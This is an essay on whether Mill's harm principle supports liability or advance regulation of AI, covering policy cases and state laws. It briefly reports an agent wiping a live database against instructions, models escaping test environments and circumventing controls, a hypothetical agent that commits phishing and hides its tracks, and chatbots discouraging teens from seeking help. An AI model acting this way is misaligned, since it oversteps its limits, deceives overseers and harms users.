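# Which AI risks fit the harm principle and which escape it

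## The harm principle and the AI risks it is applied to

Under the harm principle, a society may force a competent adult member to do something, or to stop, only to prevent harm to other people. The English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave the principle its classic form in his 1859 essay *On Liberty*, and liberals have since applied it, and argued over it, in debates about drink, gambling, speech and the sale of dangerous goods. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a newer case. LawAI's *Mapping AI Policy*, a 2026 primer from a legal research institute, counts more than 1,200 AI bills that American state lawmakers introduced in 2025, almost 150 of which became law. Some of these laws bind companies before anyone has been harmed. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents, with civil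 penalties for those that don't. Whether the harm principle permits such laws, and against which dangers, depends on requirements that the one-line version leaves out.

### Mill's two steps

Mill holds that the only rightful purpose of exercising power over a person against that person's will is "to prevent harm to others". The person's own good, "either physical or moral, is not a sufficient warrant". Power here means both legal penalties and the moral pressure of public opinion. It doesn't include advice, argument or entreaty, so anyone may use them on a neighbour who is ruining himself. The rule covers people "in the maturity of their faculties", which excludes children. Mill bases it on utility rather than abstract right, so a case for or against a restriction must ultimately rest on how the restriction affects people's interests.

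Chapter V of the essay, on applications, opens with two maxims that summarize the doctrine. The first is that individuals are not accountable to society for actions that concern nobody's interests but their own. The second is that they are accountable for actions that harm the interests of others, and that society may punish them for these, by opinion or by law, if it judges that its protection requires this. Mill immediately reinforces that last condition by warning that, although only "damage, or probability of damage, to the interests of others" can justify interference, such damage does not always justify it.

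The principle is therefore a two-step test. Society has jurisdiction over conduct that harms others or probably will. It must then ask whether interfering would do more good than leaving the conduct alone. Mill gives two reasons it might not. People may act better when left to their own discretion than under any control society could exercise, or the control may produce greater evils than it prevents.

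If a company sells hospitals an AI agent (a system that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision) to manage their drug orders, a mistaken order could injure patients, who are not parties to the sale. Under the harm principle, that risk is enough for the state to consider regulating the sale, but not enough to justify a particular regulation. A legislator who wants to require a licence must still show that licensing would prevent enough bad orders to outweigh its drawbacks, including the human errors that hospitals would go on making while they waited for approval.

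James Edwards argues in *Harm Principles* that, in Mill's version, a harm-preventing purpose is necessary but not sufficient for permissible coercion. A law with that purpose can still be wrong because it is secret, is retroactive, or violates privacy or free expression. Edwards also lists harms that belong in the second step, deciding whether a law with that purpose is justified. Punishment harms the punished and their families. A failed prosecution can do lasting harm to someone who was never convicted. Prohibition does damage even before anyone breaks it, because cautious people avoid lawful activities close to the forbidden one. For example, a law against releasing models that can help design pathogens might lead a nervous laboratory to give up its vaccine software.

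Most AI reaches the public through a market, and Mill calls trade "a social act". Selling to the public affects other people's interests, so it falls within society's jurisdiction. Mill opposed price-fixing and the official regulation of manufacture because they fail to produce the results their supporters want, but he thought it undeniable in principle that the state may act against adulterated goods or protect workers in dangerous trades. On this view, an AI company can object that a safety rule will not work or will cost too much, but not that its product is nobody else's business. Mill makes one exception, for rules meant to put a commodity out of reach, because these raise a question about the buyer's liberty. People who wanted to download open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, could object to a ban on that ground.

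### What counts as harm

Mill moves between "harm", "damage", "hurt" and "evil" and never defines harm. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg defined it more narrowly in his study of the moral limits of the criminal law, which began to appear in 1984. In Feinberg's sense, a person is harmed when someone else sets back their interests and wrongs them by violating their rights. A setback the person consented to does not count, because it violates no right, and neither does a wrong that leaves the person's interests untouched.

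The difference can reverse a result. Suppose a freelance translator loses most of her clients to a cheap AI service. Her loss of income damages her interests in the plain sense, so the case passes Mill's first step. A legislature that wanted to slow such services down could then weigh the advantages and disadvantages of doing so, although Mill would probably reject the restriction at that stage, because he gave disappointed competitors no claim to protection. On Feinberg's definition, nobody has harmed the translator, because she had no right to her clients' custom. The harm principle therefore gives no ground for a restriction, however large the losses. If the service had won those clients by breaking into her files, she would have suffered harm on either account.

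Borrowing this definition for AI policy requires caution because Feinberg was writing about crimes, while most proposed AI rules concern licences, audits and damages, where the stakes for the person under the rule are usually lower than prison. Feinberg's principle also differs in logical form from Mill's, as Edwards points out. For Feinberg, preventing harm is always a good reason for coercion, but so is preventing serious offence to others. *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes his position as holding that the only good reasons for criminal law are to prevent wrongful harm and wrongful offence to others, both subject to the maxim that no wrong is done to someone who consents. A follower of Feinberg could therefore support a ban on some grossly offensive synthetic images without proof of harm, while a strict follower of Mill would need that proof.

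Feinberg also distinguished the ordinary sense of harm from the usual legal one. An earthquake or a plague causes enormous harm in the ordinary sense, but in the legal sense only human beings can "invade" an interest, by acting negligently or perversely, alone or in organisations. This distinction matters more for AI than for burglary, because an AI agent can do damage that nobody intended. The legal question is then whose conduct, if anyone's, made the damage a harm rather than a misfortune. Candidates include the developer who trained the system, the business that installed it and the user who gave it instructions.

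### Paying afterwards and binding beforehand

Law can respond to such damage at two moments. One example can explain the terms, that of a firm that sells small businesses an AI agent to pay their invoices.

- **Liability** is a legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. If the agent sends a customer's money to a fraudster, the firm must make good the loss.
- **Negligence** is a standard under which the injurer pays only if careless. The firm pays if it skipped a check that a reasonable seller would have run, and otherwise the customer bears the loss.
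- **Strict liability** makes the injurer pay regardless of care. The firm pays even if it ran every check known to the industry.
- **Ex ante restriction** is any rule that binds before harm has happened, such as a test, register, licence, audit or ban. The firm may not sell the agent until an outside auditor has examined it.
- An **externality** is a cost that falls on people outside a transaction and is not reflected in its price. If a fault in the agent jams the payment network for a day, shops that never bought it lose sales, and nothing in the price that the firm charged its customers covered that loss.

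The distinction between intervening before harm and intervening after it is less clean than the definitions suggest. LawAI notes that liability compensates the injured afterwards and also gives companies a reason to prevent the harm now, because they may have to pay for it. Liability is also coercive, since a court that orders a company to pay is exercising power over it against its will. Under Mill's rule, that order needs a justification just as a licensing requirement does. Liberals disagree about AI mostly over when the state should use its power and on what evidence.

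The timing of legal intervention also determines who bears the burden first. Developers initially pay to comply with advance rules and typically pass the expense on to their customers. If the law intervenes only after harm occurs, victims bear the loss first and must then seek compensation through a process that, as LawAI observes, may be slow, expensive and uncertain.

### Classical liberals and libertarians

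Mill's test matters most in this debate to people who call themselves classical liberals. In *Classical Liberalism*, Tomasi traces the tradition through John Locke, Adam Smith, David Hume and F. A. Hayek, and says one of its essential features is a strong conception of economic liberty, defended mainly by its consequences. The tradition rests on a presumption in favor of freedom, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to liberals in general, that puts the burden of proof on whoever wants a restriction. Here, a classical liberal is someone who holds that presumption, trusts markets more than officials, and accepts that evidence of harm to others can override both attitudes.

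Libertarians share classical liberals' confidence in free markets and scepticism about state power, but allow the state less coercion. Classical liberals may accept coercion to supply public goods, for example, or even to fund limited welfare through taxes. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a range of libertarian views, the most extreme of which would do without government altogether and have people buy protection on private markets. The disagreement affects Mill's second step. Someone who defends economic liberty by its results can come to support a restriction if the results change, but a libertarian who defends it as a natural right will reject any restriction on a person who has violated nobody's rights, whatever good it might do.

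Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration who wrote its AI Action Plan, is a self-described classical liberal who opposes "literally almost all AI regulation", according to Compact's *AI and the Crisis of 'Classical Liberalism'*. But in the *New York Times*, he and Ben Buchanan, a former Biden administration official, argued for "appropriate guardrails", above all against catastrophic risk. These positions may be consistent, depending on what distinguishes catastrophic risk from other kinds.

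### Five categories of risk

*The AI risk repository* (Slattery, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks and sorts them by effect and by cause. The causal categories cover whether a human or an AI system brings about the harm, whether intentionally, and whether before or after release. The most recent broad classification is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (World Internet Conference, 2026), published in November and written by experts from Chinese companies and universities with contributors from other countries. It sorts risks into five areas of impact and warns that a single incident often belongs to several. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific assessment with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. It groups risks into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks.

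Mill's test requires a slightly different grouping of AI risks, because it depends on who is harmed, who acted and whether the person harmed consented. Harm to users themselves must be separate from harm to everyone else. False information, lost jobs and concentrated power can form one group, because each spreads harm across a population.

| Category | World Internet Conference | Bengio and colleagues |
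|---|---|---|
| Accidents and errors with a known victim | Critical system risks | Malfunctions (reliability) |
| Misuse for cyber or biological attack | Misuse and criminal risks | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | Catastrophic and existential risks | Malfunctions (loss of control) |
| Effects on jobs, public information and the distribution of power | Information integrity risks; social cognition and structural risks | Systemic risks (labour markets); malicious use (influence and manipulation) |
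| Harm to the user | Social cognition and structural risks | Systemic risks (human autonomy) |

*Accidents and errors with a known victim.* The World Internet Conference cites a July 2025 case in which a coding platform's AI agent wiped a company's live database, although the user had told it not to change any code for the time being. The platform quickly added safeguards, including the separation of development databases from live ones.

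In *misuse*, a person deliberately uses an AI system to harm others. The World Internet Conference reports that since April 2025 the FBI has recorded campaigns in which attackers use AI to imitate the voices of senior American officials in order to gain access to accounts, sensitive information or money. Measures against biological misuse have so far been precautionary. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards after testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

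*Loss of control* means AI systems acting against human intentions in ways people can no longer correct. In February 2026, using evidence from before December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for this but were improving in relevant areas. By November, the World Internet Conference cited models that had crossed the boundaries of their test environments and affected real systems. Anthropic disclosed three incidents in July in which badly configured tests let models reach outside systems. OpenAI disclosed an incident in August in which a model circumvented its controls and affected real infrastructure. These incidents are warning signs of loss of control more than instances of it, and the World Internet Conference still describes real-world exposure as limited.

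*Effects on jobs, public information and the distribution of power.* The Bank of Korea found that employment among people aged 15 to 29 fell by 285,000 between June 2022 and June 2026, and that 268,000 of those jobs were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment among people in their fifties rose in the same industries. The Bank could not separate AI's effect from other causes, such as changes in how firms hire. An example of harm to public information is a deepfake video, released before Ireland's 2025 presidential election, that falsely claimed the candidate Catherine Connolly had withdrawn. Effects on the distribution of power are harder to see in a single event. The Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, found in 2025 that generative AI depends on a small number of suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models, with few alternatives.

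One risk is harm to the user. Companion apps, which simulate a friend or partner, have tens of millions of users, and Bengio and colleagues report that a small share of these users show increased loneliness and less social engagement. Plaintiffs in several recent lawsuits, which LawAI summarises, allege that chatbots contributed to teenagers' suicides and discouraged young users from seeking help from parents or professionals.

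The evidence is stronger for some categories than for others. A monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, logged about 2,700 AI incidents and hazards in 2024, about 4,600 in 2025, and more than that in the first eight months of 2026. It counts media reports, so part of the rise may reflect greater press attention. It also captures frauds and deepfakes much better than slow changes in the labour market or disasters that have not occurred.

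### Where the principle comes under strain

Mill's harm principle seems made for cases like the deleted database, where there is an identifiable victim, the damage is already done, and only a few people might be held responsible. Four features make the other risks fit the principle less well.

Some harms are probabilistic, and loss of control is the clearest case. Mill holds that liberty no longer protects conduct when there is "a definite damage, or a definite risk of damage", to an individual or to the public. He says society should tolerate "merely contingent" injury for the sake of freedom. He was thinking of people whose bad habits weaken society indirectly, and he never said how likely a harm must be for the risk to count as definite. Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is, and the World Internet Conference calls both its likelihood and the conditions that would trigger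 it uncertain.

Harm from biological misuse, like harm from loss of control, can be irreversible. Holding someone accountable afterwards works only if there is someone left to compensate and something that compensation can repair. LawAI treats irreversible harm as the main reason to prefer prevention, but notes that prevention requires predicting the harm and may restrict more than it should.

Misuse of every kind also reaches its victims through a third party. The developer trains and releases a model, and a stranger uses it to commit the crime, much as a buyer might use the poisons whose sale Mill discusses. Mill first requires only that the purpose of coercion be to prevent harm to others. A few lines later, he requires that the conduct to be deterred be "calculated to produce evil to some one else", where "calculated" has its older sense of likely. Restricting a developer might meet the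 first requirement without clearly meeting the second. Mill does allow that people can do evil by inaction, but he regards making them answer for evils they failed to prevent as, comparatively, the exception.

AI's effects on jobs, information and power are diffuse, but Mill looks for "perceptible hurt to any assignable individual" or the breach of a specific duty to the public. The Korean figures show many young people out of work, but not which of them would have had a job if not for AI, or which company's product was responsible. LawAI points out that even a loss people can trace may be too small for any one of them to take to court, yet large in total.

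When an adult knowingly accepts the risk that an AI system will harm them, the case falls under Mill's first maxim and society may only advise them, as with a traveller who has heard that a bridge may be unsafe and wants to cross it anyway. But Mill requires consent to be "free, voluntary, and undeceived", and each of these conditions is open to question when a companion app is built to maximise the time people spend with it.

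## The case for relying on liability after harm occurs

Some classical liberals would rather make AI companies pay after their products injure people than regulate them beforehand. They prefer to wait because, once harm has occurred, a court can examine what went wrong, who was responsible and how much harm was done. An official who writes a rule in advance has to guess at all of this.

### Knowledge and power

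Bronwyn Howell studies regulation at the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. In an interview, Pethokoukis and Howell's *Regulating AI* (2024), she argues that nobody knows enough about general-purpose AI models to write good rules for them in advance. A drug company can test a medicine before sale because the people at risk are the ones who will take it, and scientists have a fair idea of what dose is unsafe. By contrast, some of a general-purpose model's abilities come to light only in use, and its developer may not control what other people build on it. Rules written now will therefore block some harmless things and miss some harmful ones. Howell compares them to the early rule requiring a man with a flag to walk in front of every motor car. The rule-makers had runaway horses in mind, although a car was easier to control than a horse. Pedestrians also learned to watch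 for the flag instead of the car, so they were unprepared when the flags went away.

James Broughel of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which also favours free markets, makes a similar complaint in *Rules for Robots*. The paper describes proposals for AI agencies and licences as "Ready! Fire! Aim!" rule-making, arguing that their supporters show neither that the problem exists nor that the remedy would work. But Broughel accepts regulation where existing law is inadequate and markets fail badly, and allows that existential risks may need more aggressive measures.

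Under liability, nobody has to decide in advance how dangerous an AI system is. A licensing authority must decide this before it can set the terms of a licence, and experts disagree about it more for AI than for most products. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *The Case for AI Liability* (2025) that courts need only establish what happened to the person who is suing. A company that thinks its product is safe can act on that belief and pay damages if it is wrong. Liability also gives the company a reason to use everything it knows about its own system to prevent harm, whereas a detailed rule gives it little reason to do more than comply.

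The argument about power comes from Mill, who warns that the state's preventive function is "far more liable to be abused, to the prejudice of liberty," than its power to punish. He reasons that almost any legitimate freedom can fairly be described as making some crime easier. This is especially true of general-purpose AI. A model that drafts polite letters helps fraudsters, and one that explains chemistry helps poisoners, so an official with power to restrict whatever might assist a criminal could restrict nearly everything the models do. To punish, the official must identify a particular wrong and connect it to a particular defendant. But Mill also calls precautions against crime one of the "undisputed functions of government", so his warning is a reason to weigh the drawbacks of preventive rules more carefully rather than reject all such rules.

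Howell adds that advance rules favour large companies because only they can afford to comply. Her interviewer, James Pethokoukis, notes that Google's founders were Stanford students, not IBM employees. But liability can also burden small firms. Weil reports that Kevin Frazier, a law fellow at the University of Texas, opposes state liability rules for AI partly because they would disadvantage smaller developers. In Austria, Januschewsky (2026) argues in *Neue Produkthaftung* that the EU's new product liability rules matter more than its AI Act to small businesses that build their own software. The argument about incumbents is strongest against requirements with a high fixed cost, such as an audit that costs a start-up as much as it costs a large company, whereas damages at least vary with the harm done.

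Courts can also learn from real accidents. As Polisar explains in *From Individual to System Blame*, negligence law requires people to anticipate only the dangers they could reasonably foresee. Once an accident has revealed an error, anyone who repeats it is liable, and each firm can look for its own way to avoid it. The drawback is that somebody has to get hurt first. Howell thought this tolerable in 2024 because researchers had counted only 123 AI incidents in the previous year, a tiny share of all uses. The OECD's monitor, which counts differently, now logs thousands a year. Most uses are still harmless, but Howell's argument depends on incidents being rare, so it needs rechecking as use grows.

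### Shavell's four factors

In *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983), Steven Shavell, a legal economist at Harvard, identified four factors that affect how well liability works: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer will be sued, and what liability and regulation each cost to run.

In Shavell's model in *Liability for Accidents* (2008), a firm that spends *x* on care has an accident with probability *p(x)*, and an accident would do harm *h*. The best level of care for society minimizes *x + p(x)h*.

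Suppose a firm's AI agent for paying invoices could cause outsiders a loss of $1 million. Without testing, the probability is 10%. Testing that costs $10,000 reduces it to 4%, and testing that costs $50,000 reduces it to 3%. Testing costs plus expected losses then total $100,000, $50,000 and $80,000, so the firm should spend $10,000. Under strict liability the firm pays for both the testing and the losses, so it will choose that amount. Under negligence it will also choose that amount if the court sets the standard of care there, because a firm that meets the standard owes nothing.

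Under strict liability, a judge only has to observe the harm. To apply negligence correctly, the judge must also work out how much testing was worth doing, which requires much the same knowledge that Howell says regulators lack. The argument from knowledge therefore supports strict liability better than negligence, even though Howell objects to placing all the risk on developers. Negligence also leads the careful firm in the example to sell too many agents, because the firm doesn't pay for the $40,000 expected loss that each one still imposes on outsiders.

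Liability has an advantage over regulation when the firm understands its product better than the state does, or when victims are the first to notice the harm. Regulation is
 better suited to harms that can be detected only through an investigation that the state alone is likely to carry out.

Ability to pay matters because a firm with $1 million in assets has no more to lose from a $100 million accident than from a $1 million one.

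A low chance of being sued successfully also weakens a firm's incentive to prevent harm. If only one victim in four sues successfully, the firm expects to pay a quarter of the harm it does. Courts can correct for this by multiplying damages by 1/*q*, where *q* is the probability that the injurer has to pay (so by four in this example), but only if somebody sues. Shavell gives the example of a harm that is certain to happen unless the injurer spends a hundredth of the harm's value on prevention. If the harm is smaller than the cost of a lawsuit, no victim will sue, so the injurer won't spend the money.

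Shavell argues in another paper, *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage* (2012), that liability has an administrative cost advantage over regulation. Courts examine a firm's conduct only after harm, while inspectors must also check firms that would never have hurt anyone. But each lawsuit is expensive, so liability is cheap to administer only when accidents are rare. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on lawyers, time and other costs for every dollar that reaches a victim.

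Shavell concluded in 1983 that liability suits the typical accident, but that the state should directly constrain activities with serious hazards to health or the environment. In a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1984), he found that either liability or regulation can be the better tool, but that using both is generally best because each can make up for some of the other's failings. Regulators know too little to set the right level of care, and firms facing liability take too little care because they may never have to pay in full for the harm they cause.

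### Four harms with a known victim

The table applies the four factors to AI harms that fall on particular people.

| Harm | Who knows about the risk? | Can the injurer pay? | Will the victim sue? | Cost of a case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash of a self-driving car | Mostly the manufacturer | Usually | Very likely | High, but small beside the loss |
| Defamatory output | The developer knows how often the model errs; the victim knows what is false | Usually | Only after finding out | Often more than the loss |
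| Sexual deepfake of a real person | The person who made it | Often not | Only if the culprit can be found | High |
| Discriminatory hiring tool | The vendor and the employer | Usually | Rarely, without evidence of a pattern | High for one applicant, lower for a group |

The crash seems best suited to liability, and courts have already decided a major case about a car with partial automation. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. He bent down to look for his phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. McGee admitted he had been distracted and settled with the victims separately. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami put 33% of the fault on Tesla,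 according to 凤凰网 (2026), a Chinese news site. It awarded about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss in order to punish or deter.

Tesla maintains that its technology had nothing to do with the crash, and asked the judge to throw out the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, saying that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026). Tesla's appeal was pending in July, when a coalition of business groups filed a brief arguing that the verdict creates a duty to fit cars with features that are not standard in the industry (summarised in U.S. Chamber of Commerce, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, 2026). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want the court to overturn the verdict or at least cut the punitive damages to three times the compensation, arguing that such large awards discourage useful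 innovation.

Advocates of waiting recommend this system, and it held a very rich company responsible for its product, but the verdict took more than six years. The business groups' complaint also matters, because a jury that finds a design defective in effect sets a safety standard, which the manufacturer learns of only after selling the cars. The economists Schwartzstein and Shleifer show how this can justify some regulation even for someone who cares mainly about innovation. If the risk of litigation deters firms from worthwhile activity, the state can set safety standards in advance and reduce or remove liability for firms that meet them.

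Another difficulty with relying on courts is that they learn only from the disputes that reach them, and defendants who expect to lose have a good reason to settle. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla turned down an offer to settle for $60 million. If Tesla had accepted, no jury would have decided whether Autopilot was partly to blame for these injuries.

In *Walters v. OpenAI*, the radio host Mark Walters sued over ChatGPT output that falsely described him as accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The journalist who received the output checked it and didn't publish it. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI, so Walters recovered nothing. The court found that the journalist could not reasonably have taken the output as fact, given ChatGPT's warnings about errors, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor damages. A classical liberal can accept that result, since hardly anyone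 was harmed. The harm would be greater if a lender asked a chatbot about a loan applicant, believed a similar falsehood and refused the loan, because the applicant would suffer a real loss without ever learning what caused it.

The victim of a sexual deepfake usually finds out about it but may not be able to identify the person who made it. That person may also be a teenager with no money to pay damages, and damages come too late to stop copies from spreading. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of 2025 therefore makes it a crime to publish such images and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Both measures fit the harm principle fairly easily, because each responds to an injury to an identifiable person that has already begun.

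Discrimination by a hiring tool is harder to see. Derek Mobley applied for more than a hundred jobs with employers that used screening software from Workday, and was rejected every time. He sued Workday for discrimination on grounds of race, age and disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in May 2025 she allowed other applicants over 40 to join the age claim. Neither ruling decided whether the software discriminates. A collective claim makes losses too small for one applicant to pursue worth suing over, but somebody has to suspect a pattern first. Each applicant sees only a rejection, while the vendor and the employers hold the thousands of application records that would show whether there is a pattern. On Shavell's reasoning, this counts in favour of audits.

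### Proving the case against an opaque system

Even a victim who knows whom to sue may be unable to prove the claim. Weil imagines a user who tells an AI agent to start a profitable internet business. The agent decides that the easiest way is to send phishing emails and steal people's identities, and it covers its tracks so well that a careful user would not notice. Under ordinary negligence law, the victims would have to show that the developer left out a specific precaution that would have prevented the theft, and they may not be able to identify one. Weil expects courts to ask only whether the developer followed established safety practices, not whether it was reasonable to build such an agent at all. He helped design a Rhode Island bill that would make the developer liable in cases like this one, where nobody else is at fault.

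Causation is a separate obstacle because courts traditionally hold a defendant liable only if the defendant more likely than not caused the loss. A job applicant who had a one-in-ten chance of being hired can't show that she would probably have got the job without a biased tool, even if the tool took away that chance. If every applicant is in her position, the vendor can expect never to pay damages.

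American law gives software makers further protection. Dean Ball explains in his newsletter Hyperdimensional that they disclaim responsibility in their terms of service and that courts have no settled idea of what a careful programmer does. Strict liability for defective designs is also close to negligence in practice, because an influential guide for American judges has recommended since 1998 that they weigh a design's risks against its usefulness. But no statute exempts software as such from liability, and Ball doubts that the protection will last for AI.

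The European Union tried to address the problem of proof with two directives but kept only one. The European Commission proposed the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people suing over someone's fault by letting courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that the fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want AI companies to answer for harm as other manufacturers do, while Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that the AI Act already gives Europe a full rulebook. Kokalari's side would rely on a law made up largely of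 advance rules and do without the one on liability after harm, which reverses the classical-liberal order of preference.

The EU has kept its revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, so the manufacturer is liable for a defect regardless of fault. Januschewsky notes that, as long as the manufacturer controls the software, it can also be liable for a faulty update or for failing to provide a security update. Member states have to write the directive into national law, and five days before the deadline Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

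Victims must still prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but the directive makes this easier. A court presumes that a product was defective if the manufacturer refuses to disclose relevant evidence, or if an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. Chambers' *Defective by Design* explains that the court also presumes causation if the defect is of a kind that typically causes such damage. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect or causal link is likely, and the court must then presume it (Product Law Perspective, 2026). DataGuidance notes that victims of an AI system don't have to explain its particular characteristics to qualify for this presumption.

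Manufacturers can still argue in their defence that nobody could have discovered the defect given the state of scientific knowledge when they released the product, although the directive limits when they may do so. An AI developer might well try this defence if its model behaves in a way that no test had revealed. If the defence succeeds, the victim bears the loss because of the same ignorance that Howell gives as a reason not to regulate.

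The European Union's *Directive 2024/2853* (2024) also covers only some kinds of loss. Its recitals say that purely financial loss, invasion of privacy and discrimination do not by themselves give rise to a claim. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that under these rules, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand must pay if the agent injures someone, but not if it only loses the customer's money. Of the four harms in the table, only the car crash clearly qualifies. The others depend mostly on national law, and where that law requires proof of fault, the withdrawn directive would have helped.

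### When liability is enough

Liability can control a risk without advance rules if victims find out that they have been harmed and can trace the harm to someone with the means to pay. Their losses must also be large enough to justify a lawsuit, or similar enough for many of them to sue together. They need access to the evidence and a standard of proof that someone outside the company can meet. Finally, the prospect of paying damages must make the injurer careful, which it will not do if the injurer expects to escape liability or has nothing to lose. Car crashes usually meet these conditions, but a deepfake by an anonymous stranger does not, and a biased hiring tool meets them only if someone collects the data that reveal the bias.

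Some of the conditions depend on rules that apply before any harm occurs. Mill saw this in the case of poisons. He objected to requiring a doctor's certificate for every sale, but was willing to make the seller record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose, so that there would be evidence if a crime followed. A duty to keep an AI agent's logs would similarly let a victim show later what the agent had done. It would forbid nothing and cost far less than a licence. People who want courts rather than regulators to deal with AI have good reason to support this duty, because many of the cases they are counting on would fail without such records.

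## Liberal arguments for acting before harm occurs

Liberals can argue for acting before harm occurs in two ways. One is to compare the harm a precaution prevents with the trouble it causes. Mill reasoned this way when he accepted a register of poison sales, which binds people who have harmed nobody. The other is to start from individual rights and argue that nobody may expose strangers to serious danger without their agreement, whatever the benefits. A person could accept either argument and reject the other, and they lead to quite different AI policies.

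### Mill on the sale of poisons

Mill chose poisons as his example because both murderers and innocent people buy them. If poisons were used only for murder, he writes, the state could rightly ban their manufacture and sale. But people also want them for innocent and useful purposes, such as killing rats, and a ban would stop these buyers too.

Mill accepts a compulsory label because it takes nothing away from the buyer, who "cannot wish not to know" that the bottle contains poison. He rejects a rule that every buyer must bring a doctor's certificate because the rule would make poison "sometimes impossible, always expensive" to get for legitimate uses.

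Mill instead recommends that the seller keep a register of who bought the poison, how much and why. If the buyer has no prescription, the law might also require a witness. Mill borrows the idea from the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who called it "preappointed evidence", and compares it with the signatures and witnesses that the law requires before enforcing a contract. These formalities don't stop anyone from making an honest agreement, but they make it hard to fake one. Likewise, a register is little trouble for someone buying poison to kill rats, but it requires a poisoner to leave his name. Britain had required something similar for arsenic since 1851.

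By this test, a precaution is acceptable if it makes a crime much harder to commit undetected and innocent buyers can still get the product without much trouble or expense. But a register deters criminals by exposing them to punishment, so it would do little against a poisoner who intended to die too, or who expected to be out of the police's reach afterwards.

The test also protects buyers more than sellers. Mill opposed banning drink. He also opposed reducing the number of pubs to keep temptation away from workers, since this inconvenienced everyone because a few would abuse the opportunity. But he would let the state license people who sold alcohol to drink on the premises, choose licensees of good reputation, and withdraw a licence if the keeper was to blame for repeated breaches of the peace there. On his terms, a licence that an AI company could lose through repeated carelessness would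 be easier to defend than a cap on the number of AI companies intended to make AI scarce.

Finally, Mill allows an official, or even a private person, who sees someone "evidently preparing to commit a crime" to step in before it happens. By this reasoning, an AI company could close a customer's account and call the police if the customer asked how to grow a pathogen and then how to spread it through a ventilation system. The reasoning does not extend to everyone who asks about microbiology, because most of them are not evidently preparing a crime.

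### The test applied to AI rules

Several American states now have rules that the test applies to. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, places its main duties on developers that build the largest models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

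New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it uses the same revenue threshold, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028.

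A customer identity check would be closer to the poison register than any of these duties, but neither California's law nor New York's requires one. Suppose a developer offers a version of its model that finds and exploits software flaws, a tool that security teams need and criminals want. Before granting access, the developer could record who the customer is and what the customer plans to do. This would take an honest security firm perhaps an hour, while a thief would have to leave a trail or forge an identity. The check passes Mill's test as long as nobody has to approve the stated purpose. A company or official who could refuse customers would have the same power as the doctor who issues the certificate.

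The same check would be harder to justify for an ordinary chatbot. The register recorded a purchase, but a chatbot account can hold years of questions about illness, politics or a violent spouse, and some people would stop asking if they had to give their legal names. The gain in safety would also be smaller, since most of these conversations are of no use to a criminal. The check hardly works for open-weight models, because no seller is present when someone runs a copy.

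Published safety frameworks, like warning labels, inform people about a danger without keeping the product from them. SB 53 requires a developer to publish and follow a framework it writes itself, though it may redact trade secrets. This takes nothing from customers, but it may not prevent any harm, since a company could publish a vague framework and comply with it perfectly. The framework's main value may be as preappointed evidence against the developer. If the developer promised in writing to test whether every model could help with biological weapons and then skipped the test, a victim suing for negligence can point to the missing precaution.

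Incident reports burden users even less, and officials can learn of a fault from them long before a court rules on it. In the Tesla case, a jury didn't decide who was to blame for a 2019 crash until 2025, whereas New York's law gives a developer three days to report an incident. But the definitions are narrow. SB 53 mostly covers incidents that involve death, bodily injury or an actual catastrophe, plus some cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls. The agent that wiped a company's database in July 2025 would probably not have qualified. Under Mill's test, California could also require reports of smaller failures, because they would hardly burden users and might reveal a pattern before anyone died.

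Outside audits restrict customers less than the doctor's certificate that Mill rejected, though both involve an expert. Buyers would have needed a certificate for each purchase, whereas the auditor in Illinois will examine the developer once a year, and customers can keep using its models in the meantime. A law that forbade any release until an auditor approved it would be much closer to the certificate and would need a stronger justification.

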